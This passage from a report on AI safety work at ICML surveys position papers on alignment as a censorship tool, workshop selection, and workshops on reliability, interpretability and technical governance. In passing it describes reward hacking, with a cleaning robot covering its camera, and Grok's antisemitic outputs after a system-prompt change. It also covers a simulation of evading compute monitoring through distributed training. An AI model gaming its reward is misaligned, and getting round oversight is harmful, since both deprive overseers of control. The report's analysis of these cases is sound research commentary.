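Even if the argument about jobs is right, it does not follow that safety researchers should work on the problem. Most of the recommendations are for governments and companies, and labour economists probably know more about unemployment insurance than people who study deceptive models do. The case for involving safety researchers is strongest where technical work could help directly, as with watermarks and tools for tracing training data.

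### Alignment as a tool for censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a more uncomfortable charge in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. The methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can equally stop it from discussing a massacre. They divide these methods into three stages:

| Stage | What it takes | Effect on the model | Case cited |
|---|---|---|---|
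| Filtering the training data | Very high computing costs and expertise | Fundamental: the model never learns the information | Chinese companies remove text using lists of forbidden keywords |
| Further training on preferred answers or written guidelines | Moderate to high costs and expertise | Persistent, though others can train it away | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse |
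| Hidden instructions and filters on the running system | Little money or skill | Superficial, but quick to change | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal |

About half of the prompts that Chinese models must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Government censorship has also shaped the text available for training, so some Western models withhold information when users write in Simplified Chinese, even though nobody meant to censor them.

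Companies can do this without a government. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions. Such changes were easy to make, but their effects were hard to control. After one instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler.

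Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because models without safeguards would help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They want developers to open their alignment methods and data at least to independent auditors. Since a hostile government or company would refuse, they also want standard tests that detect political bias and missing information from a model's answers alone. They favour competition, which would give users alternatives, and education, which would help users notice manipulation. They think researchers should discuss misuse honestly in their papers, and they criticise ICML's stock impact statement for making this too easy to avoid.

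The hardest objection to answer seems to be that governments can censor AI without any help from alignment research, as China already does by keeping Western models out. Ball and Hackemann raise this point but do not answer it directly. One possible answer is that alignment lets a government remove only what it dislikes from a useful product, instead of banning the product and losing its benefits.

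The cases show convincingly that censorship of AI is happening, but they only partly establish the marginal risk, which is how much alignment research adds to what censors could already do. Keyword lists are much older than alignment research, and changing a hidden instruction takes almost no skill. The lists of prompts to refuse are better evidence because they are used directly in the kind of training that alignment researchers developed. But Ball and Hackemann do not measure how much better that training makes the censorship, so the claim that progress in alignment keeps improving censors' tools is plausible but unproven.

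### What wins awards

AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists two outstanding position papers, the paper on work and a proposal to let authors rate their reviewers. In 2026 the track's two chairs separately read every paper that area chairs had nominated, and Agarwal and colleagues report that the two chairs' rankings were almost identical. The chairs gave the award to Ball and Hackemann and an honourable mention to a paper on deepfakes by Li Qiwei, Wells Lucas Santo and colleagues. The deepfake paper argues that researchers concentrate on detecting fake images, which does little to help people whose faces appear in sexual ones.

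The papers on jobs and on censorship, which both criticised the safety field, won the track's top award, while the paper on outside testing, which criticised companies, did not. All four papers honoured in 2025 and 2026 argued that machine learning researchers were neglecting something or running their own institutions badly. A 2025 paper closer to the safety field's traditional concerns, which argued that humanity faces existential risk from gradually losing influence to AI, was accepted only as a poster.

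The track was bound to favour criticism to some extent, because the chairs look for important but neglected issues, which papers defending current priorities rarely raise. An award does not mean that the judges agreed with the paper's conclusion. Only two people chose the 2026 winners, so the results are weak evidence of what machine learning researchers in general think about safety.

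## Workshops and informal meetings

For ICML 2026, held in Seoul in July, researchers submitted main-track papers in January. Workshops run on a shorter schedule, and ICML suggested 24 April as the submission date for their papers, so researchers could present newer results. Workshops are also usually non-archival, which means a workshop paper does not count as a formal publication and its authors can still publish it elsewhere. They can present unfinished work, get criticism and submit a better version to a conference later.

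Workshop organisers can invite anyone to speak, including officials and philosophers, and can put people who disagree on the same panel. ICML asks them to favour new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary subjects more than the main conference does, and to set aside much of the day for discussion and posters.

### How ICML chose the 2026 workshops

Teams of up to eight people apply to run a workshop with a two-page proposal that sets out the topic, timetable and invited speakers. For 2026, teams submitted 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before. The two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, chose 44 of them without outside reviewers and explain how in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (2026).

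Either Neu or Paquette read each proposal and dropped any with a clear shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule or a topic of little interest to ICML's audience. That left about 70, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, read them again and compared them over several video calls. The venue had room for at most a third of the shortlist, and Neu and Paquette admit that their personal taste as scientists affected the final choice. Having only two judges probably made the decisions more consistent, but another pair might well have chosen a different programme.

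In its call for workshop proposals, ICML gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to stand out, and warns that long-running series are less likely to succeed than first or second editions. Organisers therefore have good reason to choose a narrower theme, and perhaps to move between conferences.

None of the 44 workshops in 2026 covered AI safety as a whole, but going by the abstracts that ICML published, six were largely about it:

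- Mechanistic Interpretability
- Technical AI Governance Research
- Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond, on AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision (its first edition, at ICLR 2026, received 235 submissions)
- Failure Modes in Agentic AI, on reproducing, diagnosing and repairing agents' mistakes
- Pluralistic Alignment, on aligning AI with people whose values conflict
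- Trustworthy AI for Good, which brought safety researchers together with people who work on policy and AI's social benefits

Several other workshops overlapped with safety. Compositional Learning had safety and interpretability in its subtitle, and Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning covered systems that recognise the limits of their knowledge. There were also workshops on models that memorise their training data, statistical guarantees for agents, training with feedback from the real world, coding agents that people can oversee, and what philosophers would count as trustworthy.

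At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, but the chairs, Neu and Paquette, accepted only a handful to leave space for other subjects.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Six people ran this workshop in New York on 23 June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt, Percy Liang, Tom Dietterich and Adrian Weller worked at universities. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI long before most machine learning researchers took an interest.

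In *CfP*, the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people can be confident that a system which has worked well in the past will go on doing so when its inputs change, possibly because an adversary is choosing them. The organisers wanted papers on three problems:

- Robustness: how a system can recognise bad inputs and act cautiously when failure would be costly.
- Adaptation: how it can detect a large change in its surroundings, and what it should do if it is also unsure of its objective.
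- Monitoring: how people can tell whether a large system still works properly, and intervene if it doesn't.

Steinhardt's examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants, but he also wrote of keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run".

The organisers held another edition later that year at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), with 29 papers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge co-sponsored it and saw such workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. Three years later, the main tracks of the three leading conferences had only nine safety papers, by DeepSeek V4 Flash's count. CSER probably defined safety more broadly, since it described all 29 workshop papers as safety papers, but workshops do seem to have given researchers an outlet that the main tracks did not.

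The workshop returned to ICML in Sydney on 11 August 2017. ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) lists Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli as organisers alongside Steinhardt and Weller. In *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2017), they asked for papers of up to four pages and said that reviewers would see the authors' names.

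The 2017 list of problems was much closer to today's alignment research. The organisers asked how a system could learn what people value, and how it should act while still uncertain. They also asked about reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its camera. Neither subject appears in ICML's official abstract, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, perhaps because it was easier to interest a general audience in robustness.

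The workshop's influence is hard to judge. In 2019, ICML hosted a workshop on uncertainty and robustness that covered part of the same agenda, including the example of a classifier for handwritten digits that confidently assigns a digit to a picture of a cat. A 2023 main-track paper on reward model overoptimization also dealt with reward hacking. But researchers had many other reasons to work on these problems as AI systems came into wider use.

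### Mechanistic Interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argue in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers' poor understanding of neural networks causes significant problems for safety and science. The workshop began at ICML 2024, where it received over 140 submissions. Its next edition, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, and it returned to ICML on 10 July 2026.

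Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the 2026 programme partly to encourage debate between "ambitious" and "pragmatic" researchers. Broadly, ambitious researchers hope to reverse-engineer models in full, while pragmatic ones would settle for a partial understanding that helps with a particular task. A main-track paper can adopt either approach, but the main track offers little opportunity to argue about which is better.

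According to unofficial reports, the 2026 edition received about 800 submissions and accepted fewer than 200. If these figures are right, submissions have grown more than fivefold in two years, and the acceptance rate was below 25%, slightly lower than the main track's 26.6%. The two rates describe different sets of papers, so the lower rate does not mean the workshop was harder to get into.

*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work at any stage, including unpublished papers, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers that ICML had already accepted. The deadline was 8 May, eight days after main-track authors received their decisions, so those who had been rejected could submit their papers to the workshop. The 2025 workshop took both four-page and nine-page papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025).

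The same acceptance rate can reflect a strict or a lenient standard, depending on the mix of papers submitted. Suppose ICML had already accepted 100 of the 800 papers and the workshop took all of those. The workshop would then have accepted fewer than 100 of the other 700, or at most about 14%. If instead half the submissions were rough drafts that nobody would have sent to the main track, the workshop could have accepted 25% with quite a lenient standard. Without a breakdown of the submissions, nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

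Workshop organisers may also have to reject good papers for lack of poster space, because ICML gives each workshop one room for one day. The main track, by contrast, has accepted more papers as submissions have grown. A workshop acceptance is also worth less to the author than a main-track one, since it does not count as a formal publication.

### Technical AI Governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel and Bucknall, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where somebody needs to intervene, assess whether a proposed measure would succeed, or provide ways to enforce it. The governance papers in the position track are mostly arguments about what companies and governments should do, while a researcher in technical governance might study how an inspector could check that a company had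 done it.

Reuel and Bucknall helped to organise the first workshop, in Vancouver on 19 July 2025. The programme in *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, Soder and colleagues, 2025) lists at least 27 groups of presenters. The European policy institute interface announced Lisa Soder's role as co-host and explained that regulators and AI companies often lack the technical tools to carry out policies that exist on paper. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, for the 2026 edition, Soder and Wei add that the field had no regular venue of its own.

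MIRI, which supplied two organisers of the 2016 workshop, had six papers at the 2026 one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes all six, including Naci Cankaya's, which won a best paper award. It is about checking what a data centre has been doing when its owner and the inspector do not trust each other. The inspector could rerun the inputs that the owner claims to have given a model on another machine and compare the outputs.

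Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A large model performs so many additions that its outputs may not match exactly if the order changes. If the inspector has to accept a near match, the owner can hide information in the small differences.

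Cankaya found that most of this variation comes from how the developer arranged the hardware and software. If the owner records those details, the inspector can reproduce the outputs exactly without identical hardware. That would close the gap for work the owner declares, but an exact match is no evidence about work the owner leaves out. Another MIRI paper, by Cankaya and four co-authors, partly addresses this with a device that taps every cable carrying data into or out of the building. The device sends hashes (short codes calculated from the data) off-site, and auditors can later check them against the owner's records without reading the data.

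Robi Rahman's paper is less encouraging for regulators. Many proposals for controlling AI rely on finding the large clusters of chips that developers use for training. Rahman simulated training spread over many small sites, each below the size that would trigger monitoring. He found that less than $4 billion of hardware would be enough to exceed 10^26 operations, the highest threshold in current regulation. The cost would deter most people, but not a government or a large company with a strong reason to evade the rules. This was a simulation based on published experiments, so real training at that scale could be harder or easier.

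Six papers from one team at MIRI also show how much a single organisation can contribute to a small workshop. MIRI advocates an international agreement to restrict AI training, and its papers focus on the technical obstacles to such an agreement.

### Other safety workshops

The Human Interpretability in Machine Learning workshop ran from 2016 to 2020. Weller spoke there in 2017 about the difficulties of transparency, including cases where it can cause harm. In 2024 ICML hosted Next Generation of AI Safety and Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment. The first had the kind of broad theme that ICML later advised against. Actionable Interpretability, held in 2025, covered how to put interpretability findings to practical use. The GenLaw workshops brought machine learning researchers and lawyers together to discuss generative AI.

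### Socials, side events and recruiting

ICML also provides rooms for socials, which are evening meetings that participants organise around a theme. The organisers of a safety social at ICML 2023 invited people to meet authors whose papers they had read and to find collaborators. Tamirisa and Bharathi report in *ML Safety Social* that their events at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 each drew 150 to 300 people.

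ICML's *Call for Socials and Mentoring Forums* for 2026 lists AI safety as an example of a suitable theme, but none of the 12 socials at ICML in Seoul was about safety in general. The closest was on cooperative AI, which studies how AI agents can cooperate with one another and help people cooperate. Another social promoted decentralised training as a protection against a few companies gaining too much power. Rahman treats nearly the same technique as a way around regulation, so people worried about different risks from AI may disagree about whether to encourage it.

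Safety organisations also hold their own events nearby. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, held a meeting on 6 July 2026, the day ICML opened. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists speakers from OpenAI, several universities and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Earlier meetings in the series took place in cities such as Vienna and Singapore, which have also hosted the leading conferences. Discussion is off the record unless a speaker chooses otherwise. Company researchers can therefore speak more frankly than at a public poster, but outsiders learn little about what they said.

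On 7 and 8 July, South Korea's AI Safety Institute helped to run the *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security* (2026), which included a live contest in attacking AI models. The forum was open to people without an ICML registration, which was useful because general registration sold out that year, but it clashed with the first two days of the main conference.

ICML bans recruiting at its socials and directs companies to sponsorship instead. The ban does not cover independent events. After the 2025 governance workshop, its organisers held a party near the conference centre, where staff from several governments' AI safety institutes ran a "recruiting happy hour". According to *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (TAIG @ ICML, 2025), 225 people attended.

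Funders can also influence which topics get attention at workshops. At the Trustworthy AI for Good workshop in 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation funded both a prize for the best paper on cooperative AI and travel for authors with accepted papers on that topic.

### Papers or conversations?

Safety researchers disagree about whether the papers themselves are a good reason to attend. On an online forum, a researcher who thinks they are explained how he handles a session of 600 posters. He reads all the titles to narrow the list to about 60, then reads those abstracts to pick 12 to 20 posters to visit. A short question to an author can reveal an assumption that makes the result irrelevant, and authors often know about failed experiments they left out of the paper. He guessed that the conferences contain two or three times as much relevant work as safety researchers would find through their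 own forums.

Others replied that most of the value comes from meeting new people, seeing colleagues who live elsewhere and discussing research. They recommended posters to newcomers but thought them a poor use of an experienced researcher's time, because many papers are unreliable and public work on language models lags behind what AI companies know. Preprints also appear months before the conference, and their authors will often answer questions on social media.

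There are strong reasons to read papers in advance, but doing so works best for papers that other people are already discussing. The first researcher said he learned most from useful papers that nobody in his circle had noticed. He also suspected that skipping the posters had become a mark of status among senior people. A poster session takes about two hours, and many senior people spend longer than that each week reading about AI on social media.
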